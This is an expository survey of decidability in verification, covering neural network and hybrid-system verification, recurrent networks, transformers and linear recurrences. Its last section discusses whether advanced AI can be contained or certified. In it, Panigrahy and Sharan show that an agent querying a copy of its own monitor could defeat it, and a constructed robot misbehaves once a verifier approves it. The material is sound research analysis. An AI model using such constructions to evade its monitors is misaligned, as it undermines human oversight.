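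Ivanov and colleagues also proved, without assuming Schanuel's conjecture, that exact verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. For example, a neuron that computes σ(2x + b) outputs 1/(1 + e^(−b)e^(−2x)). Substituting z = e^(−x) gives 1/(1 + e^(−b)z²), in which the variable no longer appears in an exponent. Fractional weights require only a change of scale. The substitution doesn't work with a second hidden layer, because the exponent then contains the output of a sigmoid.

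The theorem of Ivanov and colleagues requires the exponentials of the biases, and of the suitably scaled input limits, to be rational. But the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem implies that e^q is transcendental for every rational q except 0. A stored network has rational biases, so it meets the condition only if they are all zero. They call the condition mild because tiny changes to the parameters can satisfy it, but the proof then applies to the changed network rather than the original one.

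The same classical theorem makes it possible to avoid this problem when all the biases and limits are rational. Their exponentials are then all powers of a single transcendental number c. Quantifier elimination can treat c as a free variable and reduce the question to the signs of polynomials in c. Such a polynomial is zero at c only if all its coefficients are zero, so computing enough digits always determines its sign.

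For deeper networks, a tool that works to within a tolerance, such as dReach, can check the hybrid system. Ivanov and colleagues instead chose Flow*, which computes ranges that contain all of the system's possible behaviour. Flow* isn't guaranteed to give an answer, but it can handle larger systems. They tested it on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to roll back and forth to get up a hill. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons. A controller normally passes the exercise if its average score over 100 test runs is at least 90.

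Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove that the controller scores at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They split this range into 13 pieces and succeeded on 12 of them, each in 8 to 24 minutes. The proof failed for positions between −0.6 and −0.59. When they ran the controller from −0.6, it scored 88.

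## Counters, unbounded loops and recurrent networks

Tank levels, clock readings and the values inside a neural network are real numbers, but questions about systems with such variables can be undecidable. Tarski's method decides one formula at a time, and a system that may repeat a step any number of times does not reduce to one formula. Repetition can also make a real variable behave like a whole number.

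### Storing a counter in a real variable

A counter machine is a minimal computer with a numbered list of instructions and a few counters, each holding a whole number. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, or jump to another line if the counter is 0. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that two counters are enough to imitate any program. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every counter machine, whether it halts.

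A hybrid system can imitate such a machine with one real variable per counter. When the counter holds m, the variable x holds 1/2ᵐ.

| Counter instruction | Operation on x |
|---|---|
| Set m to 0 | x := 1 |
| Add 1 to m | x := x/2 |
| Subtract 1 from m | x := 2x |
| Test whether m is 0 | test whether x = 1 |

A further variable q holds the current line number, and a loop carries out one instruction per pass. Take a machine that moves the contents of counter m into counter n. On line 1, it goes to line 3 if m is 0, and otherwise subtracts 1 from m and goes to line 2. On line 2, it adds 1 to n and returns to line 1. On line 3, it halts. With y = 1/2ⁿ, the corresponding program in the logic dL is

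( (?(q = 1 ∧ x = 1); q := 3) ∪ (?(q = 1 ∧ x < 1); x := 2x; q := 2) ∪ (?q = 2; y := y/2; q := 1) )*

If m is 3 and n is 0, then x and y start at 1/8 and 1. They become 1/4 and 1/2, then 1/2 and 1/4, then 1 and 1/8, and the program reaches q = 3. The same translation works for every counter machine, and the halting line is reachable exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that decided reachability for all hybrid systems would therefore solve the halting problem. Limiting the range of the real variables does not make reachability decidable, because x and y already stay between 0 and 1.

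Continuous motion can replace the assignments. To halve the level in tank x, one pump drains it at 2 units per minute while another fills an empty tank z at 1 unit per minute, and both stop when x is empty. Tank z then holds half the original amount, which the pumps can return to x at equal rates. Draining x at 1 and filling z at 2 doubles the level instead. Every level in this model changes at a constant rate, so the differential equations are about as simple as they can be.

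In 1995 Thomas Henzinger and colleagues used encodings of this type to help determine which classes of hybrid systems are decidable. They found that a single variable that can switch between two rates while keeping its value is enough to make reachability undecidable, even if every other variable is an ordinary clock.

### Hybrid systems that an algorithm can decide

Three well-known classes of hybrid system avoid the problem by limiting what the system can remember.

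The only continuous variables in **timed automata**, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in the early 1990s, are clocks. Every clock runs at rate 1, a jump may reset it to 0, and conditions compare it with fixed whole numbers. If there is one clock and the largest number it is compared with is 2, only six cases matter: the clock is at 0, between 0 and 1, at 1, between 1 and 2, at 2, or above 2. With several clocks, the order of their fractional parts also matters, because it determines which clock reaches a whole number next. The number of cases is still finite, so a program can search them all.

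**Initialised rectangular automata** allow uncertain rates. A level might rise at anything between 1 and 2 centimetres per second in one mode and fall in another. A jump that changes a variable's range of rates must also reset the variable to a value from a fixed range. Henzinger and colleagues proved that reachability is decidable for these automata by translating them into timed automata. A variable that always rises at rate 2 is a clock in different units, and two such variables can track the slowest and fastest behaviour of an uncertain one. The tank model breaks the reset rule because tank x keeps its level when its pump starts.

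**Systems whose jumps reset every continuous variable** can have more complicated motion. Each jump places the variables in a fixed set, whatever their values were before. A printer that returns its head to the home position before every job behaves like this. It is then enough to check, for each pair of jumps A and B, whether the motion can go from some state where A lands to some state where B is possible. If the motion has a formula in real arithmetic, for example because its solutions are polynomials in time, Tarski's method can decide this. The answers form a finite graph, and reachability becomes a search through that graph. Gerardo Lafferriere, George Pappas and Shankar Sastry published this result in 2000.

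The car at the stoplight fits none of these classes because, like almost any vehicle, it keeps its speed and position when it switches from accelerating to braking. Its proof therefore needed an invariant that a person or a search program had to find.

### Discrete and continuous parts are equally hard

It would be natural to blame undecidability on the mixture of programs and physics. Platzer (2012), in *The Complete Proof Theory of Hybrid Systems*, points out that either part alone is enough to define whole-number arithmetic. On the discrete side, the formula

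⟨x := 0; (x := x + 1)*⟩ x = n

is true exactly when n is 0 or a positive whole number. On the continuous side, the equations x′ = y and y′ = −x produce a sine wave, whose evenly spaced zeros can play the part of the whole numbers. By Gödel's theorem, no list of axioms that a machine can recognise proves every true formula of dL.

dL still has a weaker kind of completeness. Platzer proved that its axioms could derive every true formula about hybrid systems if an oracle supplied every true formula about differential equations, with no loops or assignments in those formulas. This is completeness relative to the continuous part. In 2012 he proved the same for an oracle that supplied only the true formulas about discrete programs. No algorithm can implement either oracle, but the theorems show that dL has every rule it needs to combine the two parts. They also show that a method for either part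 would carry over to the other.

The discrete version uses Euler's method, which replaces x′ = f(x) with the loop (x := x + h·f(x))*, where h is the step length. Suppose a particle circles the origin at distance 1, following x′ = y and y′ = −x, and its squared distance must stay below 1.1. The true motion keeps this value at exactly 1, but each Euler step multiplies it by 1 + h². With h = 0.01, the approximation crosses 1.1 after about 9.5 units of time, and with h = 0.001 after about 95. A short enough step works up to any given time limit, but no step length works forever. Platzer's axiom therefore lets the step length depend on the time limit: for every time limit, there are a tolerance and a largest step length such that every shorter step keeps the approximation safely inside the bound.

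### Properties that survive small disturbances

Some of these encodings are physically unrealistic. When the counter reaches 33, the level in a tank one metre deep is about the width of an atom, and the pumps must still halve it exactly. Several researchers have therefore asked what an algorithm can prove if a property counts as true only when it still holds under small disturbances. Two results from 2026 recover completeness, one for reaching a goal and the other for staying safe over a limited time.

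Abou El Wafa and Platzer, in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, define a part of dL in which robustness follows from the way a formula is written. Claims use strict comparisons such as x > 0, and assumptions use non-strict ones such as x ≥ 0. If a claim is true, it then remains true when the values change by a small enough amount. The user does not have to choose a tolerance. A controller in this language cannot test whether x equals v exactly, but it can test whether v − 0.1 < x < v + 0.1, which is all that a real sensor could do anyway. The precise conditions are:

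- "There exists" may range over all real numbers, but "for every" only over a closed interval.
- Formulas with ⟨ ⟩, which claim that some run reaches a goal, may contain unlimited loops and motions of unlimited duration. Their tests and evolution domains must be strict.
- Formulas with [ ], which make a claim about every run, may not contain loops. Their tests and evolution domains must be non-strict, and each motion must stay in a bounded region and end within a bounded time.

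Under these conditions, dL can prove every true sentence without an oracle. A program that searches through all proofs will eventually find one for each true sentence, so the class is semi-decidable.

It isn't decidable, because the counter machine fits these conditions after a small change. A counter variable is either 1 or at most 1/2, so we can replace the tests x = 1 and x < 1 with the strict tests x > 3/4 and x < 3/4, and the exact tests of q with narrow ranges. "Some run reaches the halting line" is then a permitted sentence. An algorithm can confirm it when the machine halts, but no algorithm can always refute it when the machine runs forever.

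So if a controller can reach an unsafe state, the search is certain to find a proof that it can, provided the unsafe region is an open set and the model meets the conditions. The search is not guaranteed to find a proof that a looping controller always stays safe. Abou El Wafa and Platzer explain that they had to exclude loops from [ ] formulas because [x := 0; (x := x + 1)*]P means that P is true of every whole number, and no algorithm can confirm all the true statements of that form.

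They also obtain a decision procedure for bounded sentences that are robustly determined, meaning that either the sentence or a strict version of its negation is true. Loops must also be bounded, or the procedure would solve the halting problem. In general, it is difficult to know in advance whether a sentence is robustly determined.

Platzer and Qian (2026), in *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization*, deal with safety. Their theorem covers polynomial differential equations over a time limit T, with a bounded starting set and a bounded safe set that real arithmetic can describe. They call such a system robustly safe if two things are true:

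- Every starting state is in the safe set.
- From every starting state, and every state on the edge of the starting set, the system is strictly inside the safe set at all later times up to T.

dL can prove every true statement of this kind, and an algorithm can find the proof. A second algorithm always halts. Given a level of disturbance δ, it either proves robust safety or correctly reports that a disturbance of that size can make the system unsafe.

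An earlier definition with a complete set of axioms required a margin at the start too. This made it unsuitable for loop invariants, since each cycle may begin on the invariant's boundary. Another earlier definition, which allows small errors in the differential equations themselves, can handle loop invariants but lacks a complete set of axioms. Platzer and Qian give the example of a cart that must stay between −2 and 2. Its controller acts at least every half unit of time, choosing velocity −1 at positions of 1 or more, velocity 1 at positions of −1 or less, and any velocity from −1 to 1 in between. A cart at −2 has no margin, but it immediately moves inwards. The new definition allows this, so the proof of one cycle extends to any number of cycles.

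The definition also allows disturbances that start at zero and grow. For example, an object might accelerate from rest at position 0 and be required never to move backwards past 0. Even a tiny constant backward push breaks this requirement at the start, but a push that grows as t/4 does not, because the object's own speed grows faster.

The spring with friction meets this definition, because if its energy measure 4x² + y² starts at 4 or less, it is strictly below 4 at every later moment. The stoplight car's invariant does not meet it, because a car whose stopping distance exactly equals the remaining gap preserves that equality while it brakes. That invariant can be proved for other reasons, but tightly designed controllers can fall outside the theorem. The theorem also only helps with checking an invariant that someone has already found, not with finding one.

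### Recurrent networks

The networks in the aircraft and image benchmarks take a fixed number of inputs and compute their outputs in one pass. A recurrent network reads a sequence of any length, one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and computes each new state from the previous one and the next symbol. For example, a recurrent spam filter could read an email word by word and output a score at the end.

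Bollig proves that no algorithm can determine, for every recurrent network with ReLU neurons and a sigmoid output, whether some email would get a score of at least 1/2. The same is true for scores of more than 1/2 and exactly 1/2.

The proof starts from a puzzle that Emil Post showed to be undecidable in the 1940s. Each letter of an alphabet has two translations into strings of 0s and 1s, and the puzzle asks whether some word has the same translation both ways. Suppose the translations are:

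| Letter | First translation | Second translation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 110 |
| b | 101 | 1 |

The word "ab" is a solution, because both translations give 1101. No algorithm can find out for every such table whether a solution exists.

Reading a string's digits backwards after a binary point turns the string into a number. For example, 1101 becomes 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875. Appending a digit d to a string changes its number from p to (p + d)/2, which requires only addition and multiplication by a fixed number. Appending 101 changes p to 5/8 + p/8. If every translation begins with 1, which a simple recoding can ensure, different strings give different numbers.

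The network keeps one such number for each translation, p₁ and p₂. For "ab", p₁ goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.6875, and p₂ goes from 0 to 0.375 to 0.6875. The network computes (p₁ + 1 − p₂)/2, which is 1/2 exactly when p₁ = p₂. It then subtracts 1/2 and applies the sigmoid, so its output is 1/2 exactly when the word solves the puzzle.

Each letter needs its own update rule, but a recurrent network has a single fixed set of weights. The network therefore has separate neurons for each letter. When a different letter arrives, the network subtracts 1 from those neurons' sums, and ReLU turns the result into 0. Bollig constructs this with probabilistic finite automata, which move at random between a few states, and p is the probability of ending in an accepting state. For the "at least" version, he uses the fact that p(1 − p) reaches its maximum, 1/4, only at p = 1/2.

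The result depends on exact arithmetic and inputs of unlimited length. The weights are ordinary fractions, but the hidden state needs more digits with every symbol. If the sequence has at most 100 symbols, the network can be unrolled into a feed-forward one. Linear real arithmetic can then decide the question, because a sigmoid is at least 1/2 exactly when its input is at least 0. If every number has a fixed number of bits, the hidden state has finitely many values, and a search could in principle check them all. But a hidden state of 100 numbers with 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible values, so a practical method must group them. Bollig also notes that the question is decidable if the hidden neurons can output only 0 or 1.

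### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also accept sequences of any length. Their attention layers let each position take a weighted average of information from other positions, giving more weight to positions that score higher. In one of Bollig's examples, a single small transformer recognises sorted lists of numbers of any length. At each position, the first layer finds the largest number so far and compares it with the current one. The second layer checks whether the two differed at any position.

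The general transformer architecture generates its output one symbol at a time and reads what it has already written. With exact numbers and unlimited output, it can imitate any Turing machine, so most questions about its behaviour are undecidable. Bollig reports that there are no general decidability results for transformers yet, and that the few papers on verifying them study robustness. He considers the search for decidable architectures an important open area.

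Fixing the input and output lengths turns the question into one about formulas over the real numbers. Attention multiplies values that both depend on the input, so these formulas contain products of variables. If attention goes only to the highest-scoring positions and the other layers use ReLU, the whole network can be expressed in real arithmetic, and any such question about it is decidable. Standard attention uses softmax, which contains exponentials, so the question again involves Tarski's open problem of whether real arithmetic with exponentiation is decidable.

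An actual language model runs on rounded numbers and has a limited context window, so questions about a single output are decidable by trying every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 symbols and a window of a million, there are about 10^5,000,000 full-length inputs, far too many for this kind of decidability to be of practical use.

### Repeated linear updates

Counter machines choose between instructions, and recurrent networks receive new input at every step. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide even the simpler case of a loop that does neither and repeatedly applies one fixed linear update from a single starting point.

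Consider the sequence that starts 1, 1 and in which each new term is the previous term minus twice the one before it:

1, 1, −1, −3, −1, 5, 7, −3, −17, −11, 23, 45, −1, −91, …

The value −1 appears again at the thirteenth term, after the sequence has gone as high as 45. It never appears after that. This is hard to prove, but it follows from a theorem that Trygve Nagell proved in 1948.

In a linear recurrence of order k, each term is a fixed linear combination of the previous k terms. The Skolem problem is to decide whether a given linear recurrence of integers has a term equal to 0. Adding 1 to every term above gives a linear recurrence of order 3, so deciding whether −1 appears after the thirteenth term is an instance of this problem. According to *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026), the Skolem problem is equivalent to deciding whether a while loop with a linear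 update and a linear condition on integers terminates.

The problem was still open in November 2026, after almost 90 years, according to *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (Hagihara, 2026). A theorem by Thoralf Skolem, Kurt Mahler and Christer Lech shows that the zeros of a linear recurrence consist of finitely many isolated ones and finitely many regular patterns such as "every third term". But no known proof gives a point after which no more isolated zeros can occur, so a search for them has no known stopping point.

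The difficulty depends on the roots of a polynomial that the recurrence determines, because each term is a combination of powers of these roots. If one root is larger in absolute value than all the others, its powers eventually outweigh the rest, and only finitely many terms need checking. If several roots share the largest absolute value, their powers can nearly cancel each other again and again. Algorithms can decide the problem up to order 4, and for any order if at most three roots share the largest absolute value, but order 5 is open in general (Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2026, *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*).

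Their own paper proposes an explicit limit. Let H be the largest of the order and the absolute values of the coefficients and starting terms. If a certain strengthening of Harald Cramér's conjecture on gaps between primes is true, then, for large enough H, no isolated zero lies beyond

e^(e^(10·H·ln H)).

They argue that a zero beyond this limit would lie in an unusually long stretch with too few primes of a type that includes almost all primes. Checking every term up to the limit would decide the problem, but even for H = 12 the limit has about 10¹²⁹ digits. *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) identifies a further weakness in the algorithm, which needs the conjecture to give correct answers as well as to stop. Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm for exponentials needs Schanuel's conjecture only to stop. Without any conjecture, Luca and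 colleagues prove that zeros beyond the limit are extremely rare. They obtain an algorithm that checks any recurrence for zeros at all positions except a set of density zero.

For recurrences without repeated roots, *Certified p-adic normal forms* (2026) lists another conditional result, which assumes two different conjectures from number theory.

Safety requirements more often concern whether a quantity stays on one side of a limit. The positivity problem is to decide whether every term of a recurrence is positive, or in some versions at least 0. It is at least as hard as the Skolem problem, because the squares of a recurrence's terms also form a recurrence, and they are all positive exactly when no term is 0. A weaker question, whether all terms from some point on are at least 0, is decidable for recurrences without repeated roots. *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate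 and GCD inequality* (2026) credits this result to Joël Ouaknine and James Worrell.

Hagihara studies recurrences of order 3 whose coefficients may change with n, which also arise in loop verification. For certain classes of these, a procedure searches for a condition that implies every term is positive and carries over from each term to the next, much like a loop invariant, while also looking for a term that isn't positive. It halts on every input except some positive sequences whose starting values lie in a particular plane.

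For differential equations, a version of the same problem is whether the solution of a linear equation ever reaches 0. *On the Zeros of Exponential Polynomials* (Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2023) proves that this is decidable over a limited time if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The hard case is a curve that seems to touch 0 without crossing it, since no finite number of digits can confirm the contact. Assuming the conjecture, the paper's method also works over unlimited time for equations up to order 8. The paper also shows that deciding at order 9 whether a solution has infinitely many zeros would require a major advance in number theory. According to Platzer and Qian, a complete method for safety proofs without their robustness condition would have to solve the limited-time problem.

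Most engineered controllers avoid the hard cases because their designers make deviations die out. The hot liquid, for example, is at 20 + 80 · 0.9ⁿ degrees after n seconds, so every reading after the first ten is below 48. Checking those ten is enough to find out whether a reading is ever exactly 50. The same approach works for any stable linear system that settles at a value other than the one being checked for.

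### Questions about whole numbers that remain decidable

**Addition without multiplication.** Presburger arithmetic allows whole-number variables, addition, comparison, all the logical connectives and both quantifiers. Multiplication by a fixed number is also possible, because 3k is k + k + k. Many claims about loops and arrays need nothing else. Suppose a program processes an array of 3j cells in groups of three, and group k starts at cell 3k. The claim that it never reads past the end is

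∀j ∀k ( 0 ≤ k ∧ 3k < 3j → 3k + 2 < 3j ).

This is true for whole numbers but fails for some real numbers, such as k = 0.5 and j = 1. A solver that treated the variables as reals would report a bug that doesn't exist.

Quantifier elimination works here too, but the language must include divisibility by fixed numbers, as in "3 divides a". Over the reals, "there is an x with a ≤ 3x ≤ b" simplifies to a ≤ b. Over the integers, it simplifies to the condition that one of a, a + 1 and a + 2 is divisible by 3 and at most b. Adding divisibility by fixed numbers does not affect decidability.

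**Linear constraints on reals and integers together.** A formula may combine both types of variable as long as it never multiplies two variables. This is enough for a controller that reads its sensors every 0.05 seconds. The requirement that a reading follows every event within 0.05 seconds is

∀t ( t ≥ 0 → ∃k ( k is an integer ∧ t ≤ 0.05k ∧ 0.05k ≤ t + 0.05 ) ).

The formula covers an unlimited number of readings without unrolling. If the sampling period is a variable p instead of a fixed number, the formula contains the product pk, and an answer is no longer guaranteed. The same language can describe a ReLU network whose inputs include whole numbers, such as the number of passengers in a lift.

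If every integer variable has a lower and an upper limit, "for every" becomes a finite chain of "and", and "there exists" a finite chain of "or". Any formula can then be decided, even if it multiplies variables. Integers in real software are always bounded in this way because they have a fixed number of bits. Two 32-bit counters have 2⁶⁴ combinations of values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is too many to list. Solvers instead translate the individual bits into propositional logic and often rule out most combinations at once.

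A bounded model can also be more accurate than an unbounded one. A 32-bit counter that increments every millisecond returns to 0 after about 49.7 days. A proof that treats the counter as an unbounded integer does not cover what the controller does when it wraps around.

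## Open-ended claims about arbitrary programs and general AI

The requirement "no successor of this system ever causes harm" leaves open how long it applies, which programs it covers and where they will run. The braking requirement fixed all three because it concerned one set of equations, one obstacle and the time until the car stops. An invariant removes the time limit, but someone still has to supply the program and the equations. No general method can check a requirement on the behaviour of every possible program. Several authors draw the much stronger conclusion that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI.

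### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the functions that programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The proof also works for properties of visible actions, such as opening a valve, as long as programs with the same visible behaviour either all have the property or all lack it.

To prove this for "never opens the valve", we start with a silent program that runs forever and does nothing visible. It has the property, and some other program B lacks it. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that simulates M on w without any visible action, then behaves like B if the simulation ends. The new program stays silent if M never halts on w and behaves like B if M halts, so it has the property exactly when M never halts on w. An algorithm that decided the property would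 therefore solve the halting problem. For a property that the silent program lacks, the same construction works with a B that has it.

Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text or running time. Reading a program is enough to tell whether it contains a "while" loop. The Alignment Forum's page *Rice's theorem* gives the example of whether a program halts within five steps, which can be checked by running it for five steps.

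In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to harmful actions. They described a program that runs an arbitrary second program and then does something harmful, so the first program does harm exactly when the second halts. They argued that a superintelligent machine might run any program, so guaranteeing its safety would require solving the halting problem.

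*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question in November 2026. The conjecture holds for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, so no test of practical length will find a violation.

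For three kinds of undecidable requirement, Pérez-Acle works out whether a machine can at least confirm one of the two answers.

| Requirement | Can a machine confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden action | yes | no |
| Its published output is the same for either of two secrets | no | no |
| It eventually answers every request | no | no |

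A forbidden action shows up in a finite record of the run, and nothing the program does later can undo it. A finite record can't show that a request will never be answered, because the program may only be slow. Nor can it confirm compliance with the third requirement, which involves infinitely many requests. In general, a machine can confirm a property of visible behaviour only if a finite record is always enough to establish it for good.

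### Robots that never stop

In *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) proved a version of Rice's theorem for robots' control programs. The original theorem does not apply directly to these programs, which never finish and must respond to each input within a bounded time. In their model, a robot forever repeats a cycle of reading its sensors, performing a limited number of instructions and acting. Its behaviour is the set of all endless sequences of situations and responses it can produce, and it satisfies a property if every sequence in that set does.

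The theorem covers non-trivial properties that meet two conditions, which Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call regularity. First, a sequence that violates the property must still violate it if a period of idling is added before it. Second, if idling forever violates the property, it must still do so after any finite period of activity. They give ethical behaviour and obeying the traffic rules as examples.

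No algorithm can tell from every robot's program whether the robot satisfies the property, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Suppose that an idle robot satisfies the property and robot N does not. A new robot idles while simulating a Turing machine, a few instructions per cycle, and starts to behave like N if the simulation halts. It violates the property exactly when the Turing machine halts. If idling itself violates the property, the new robot instead behaves like a robot that satisfies it until the simulation halts, and then goes idle.

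The robot needs unlimited memory for this simulation, or a connection to an outside computer that has it. The theorem does not cover controllers with fixed memory and no such connection, or requirements that apply only for a fixed time from the start. For example, "The arm does not move in the first minute" is not regular, because a sequence that violates it no longer does so if the robot idles for two minutes first.

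In a second theorem, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove that no verifier is always right, even if it is not an algorithm and can read the robot's program and put the robot through any finite trial before giving a verdict. They construct a robot that waits for the verdict and misbehaves if it is favourable. The robot needs access to the verdict, so the proof does not apply to an inspector who keeps it secret, although the first theorem still rules out an infallible algorithm.

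### Accurate, trusted and as good as people

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) argue that an AI system can have at most two of three qualities, which they define as follows:

- **Accurate:** every answer the system gives is correct, though it may say "don't know".
- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate.
- **Human-level:** whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

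Let A be a system that judges whether programs always halt. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that takes as input a program P and a supposed record of A's run on P. G checks whether the record is genuine and ends with A concluding that P always halts. If so, G runs P on G's own input and outputs something different from P's result. Otherwise, G stops at once.

If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly reported that P halts. But A can never report that G halts. If it did, someone could give G its own text and the record of that report, and G would have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. So A must answer "don't know", even though anyone who trusts A has a short proof that G always halts.

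The proof is correct, but it gives little reason to think that people reason better than machines. The human proof has "A is accurate" as a premise, and A could also prove the same conditional, "if A is accurate, then G always halts". A cannot then assert that G halts, because G would call itself forever on the record of that verdict, and the verdict would be false. A second AI system that trusts A can certify G as easily as a person can. The theorem therefore distinguishes a system from its outside judges, whether people or machines. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior.

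They extend the result to any non-trivial property of program behaviour, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided A always finishes and never enters such a state itself. They also prove a version for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers. Retraining A to recognise G does not help, because the retrained system has a new G of its own.

All these programs call the system that evaluates them. A braking controller does not need to do this, but an AI agent that can query a copy of its own monitor could do it easily. The theorem is therefore more relevant to monitors of such agents than to verifiers of ordinary controllers.

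### Systems that rewrite themselves

A stronger argument, from 2026, is that no AI system can be both general and permanently certifiable. It treats an update as a function that turns each program into its next version. The question is whether a program's safety status is the same before and after the update. If the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, then so does the answer. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can answer the question for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. According to the argument, a safety certificate can therefore last only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing, and such a system is no longer general.

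The undecidability result is correct, but it does not support the conclusion about certificates. Suppose the property is "answers every request", and the update makes every program ignore all requests except the first. A program's status stays the same exactly when it already left some request unanswered, and no algorithm can determine this in general. But if we know that a program answers every request, we also know that the update will break this property. The difficulty comes from not knowing the program's current status, which a certificate would provide.

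Some systems can also change and keep their certificate. The stoplight proof covers any controller that accelerates only when condition χ is true. A manufacturer could place a fixed check of χ between a neural network and the accelerator, and retrain the network every night. The same proof would cover every version, even though the car's behaviour would change with each one.

A defender of the argument can reply that such a car is not general, because it cannot turn into an arbitrary program. If "general" means that, the conclusion is little more than a restatement of Rice's theorem. But "general" usually means able to perform a wide range of tasks, and a system can do that without being allowed to install arbitrary code.

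Another claim in the argument is that only an equally general AI could supervise a general AI, so each supervisor would need its own supervisor. Proof checkers are a counterexample. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath, which can check proofs that it could never have found. The updates must not be able to change the checker, because an old checker cannot in general approve an equally strong replacement by proving it sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no sufficiently strong, consistent formal system can prove its own consistency.

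A version for finite machines relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement is true in every finite structure. This rules out a general method for certifying that a system is safe on all possible finite hardware, but a manufacturer needs a certificate only for the hardware it sells.

### Choosing a program that can be verified

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge answered Alfonseca and colleagues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They wrote that Rice's theorem rules out any single procedure that works for every program, but that engineers want to know about particular programs. They compared this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

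An online essay, *Design, Implement and Verify*, adds that if Rice's theorem ruled out safe AI, it would also seem to rule out all useful software. Programmers develop a program together with the reasons why it works, rather than picking one at random and then trying to prove that it works. Some researchers who proved the impossibility results draw the same lesson. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call for methods that make AI systems correct by construction. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, 2024) proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and recommends architectures that are guaranteed to halt and are built from operations already proven to be aligned.

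Tegmark and Omohundro turn this into a proposal for powerful AI. AI systems would write programs and proofs that the programs meet their specifications, and secure hardware would run only programs with valid proofs. They expect that the deployed programs would mostly not be neural networks, because they consider the inner workings of neural networks too messy to verify. Other AI tools would first have to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

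The reply refutes the claim that verified AI is impossible in principle, but it does not show that anyone can verify a particular AI system. It is also weaker for systems that run code their engineers did not choose. The CSER researchers suggested that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, but many current AI agents write and run programs as part of their work, so whoever supervises them has to judge those programs.

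Even then, the supervisor does not have to classify every program correctly. Pérez-Acle describes the task as finding a checkable set that contains every program the supervisor must allow and no forbidden ones. For example, the Linux kernel's verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to a running kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones. Such a verifier is useful if programmers can write what they need in a form it accepts.

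### Does every true safety property have a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro also make the stronger claim that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems) and on computers having only finitely many states. If the claim holds, the lack of a proof would always mean a weakness that, in an adversarial world, a sufficiently capable AI might find.

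In logic, a model of a set of axioms is any structure in which all of them are true. The completeness theorem for first-order logic states that any statement true in every model of the axioms can be proved from them. A safety engineer usually cares about only one of those models, such as the actual real numbers or the actual sequence of a program's steps.

This makes no difference for real arithmetic. Its axioms are complete, so every sentence that is true of the real numbers is true in every model and has a proof. If the braking requirement had no proof, some speed, braking rate and distance would violate it.

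The Peano axioms are true of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of structures with extra elements larger than all of these. In one of these structures, a program that never opens a valve at any ordinary step may open it at an extra step with infinitely many steps before it. The claim "it never opens the valve" is then true of the program but false in that structure, so it can't be proved from the axioms. Nobody can exploit this, because no computer ever reaches that step.

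Pérez-Acle shows how to write such a program for any sound checker, much as Fenner did for halting. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the valve if it finds one. If the checker accepted such a certificate, the program would be unsafe, so a sound checker accepts none. The search therefore never ends, and the valve stays shut. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the checker's code.

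Given the premise about finite states, the claim does hold for a computer that receives no new input. A deterministic program with m bits of memory, including its position in the code, has at most 2ᵐ states. If it has done nothing forbidden after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will never do anything forbidden. The record of those steps proves this. But with 100 bits, the record has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps, and a computer that checks a billion steps per second would need 40 trillion years. Shorter proofs often exist, but Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some programs whose length is only proportional to m.

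The premise does not extend to a computer that controls something continuous, such as the tanks whose levels imitated a counter machine. For every sound set of axioms that a machine can recognise, there is a controller and a system of such tanks that never reach a forbidden state, but the axioms cannot prove this. This result requires exact tank levels, so it refutes the claim for mathematical models more than for real tanks.

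Tegmark and Omohundro's practical advice does not depend on the stronger claim. A design without a safety proof may be safe, but without a proof an operator cannot distinguish it from an unsafe one. Whether or not the design is safe, it is sensible to replace it with one that has a proof, if such a design exists and does the job.

### Rewriting an open-ended requirement

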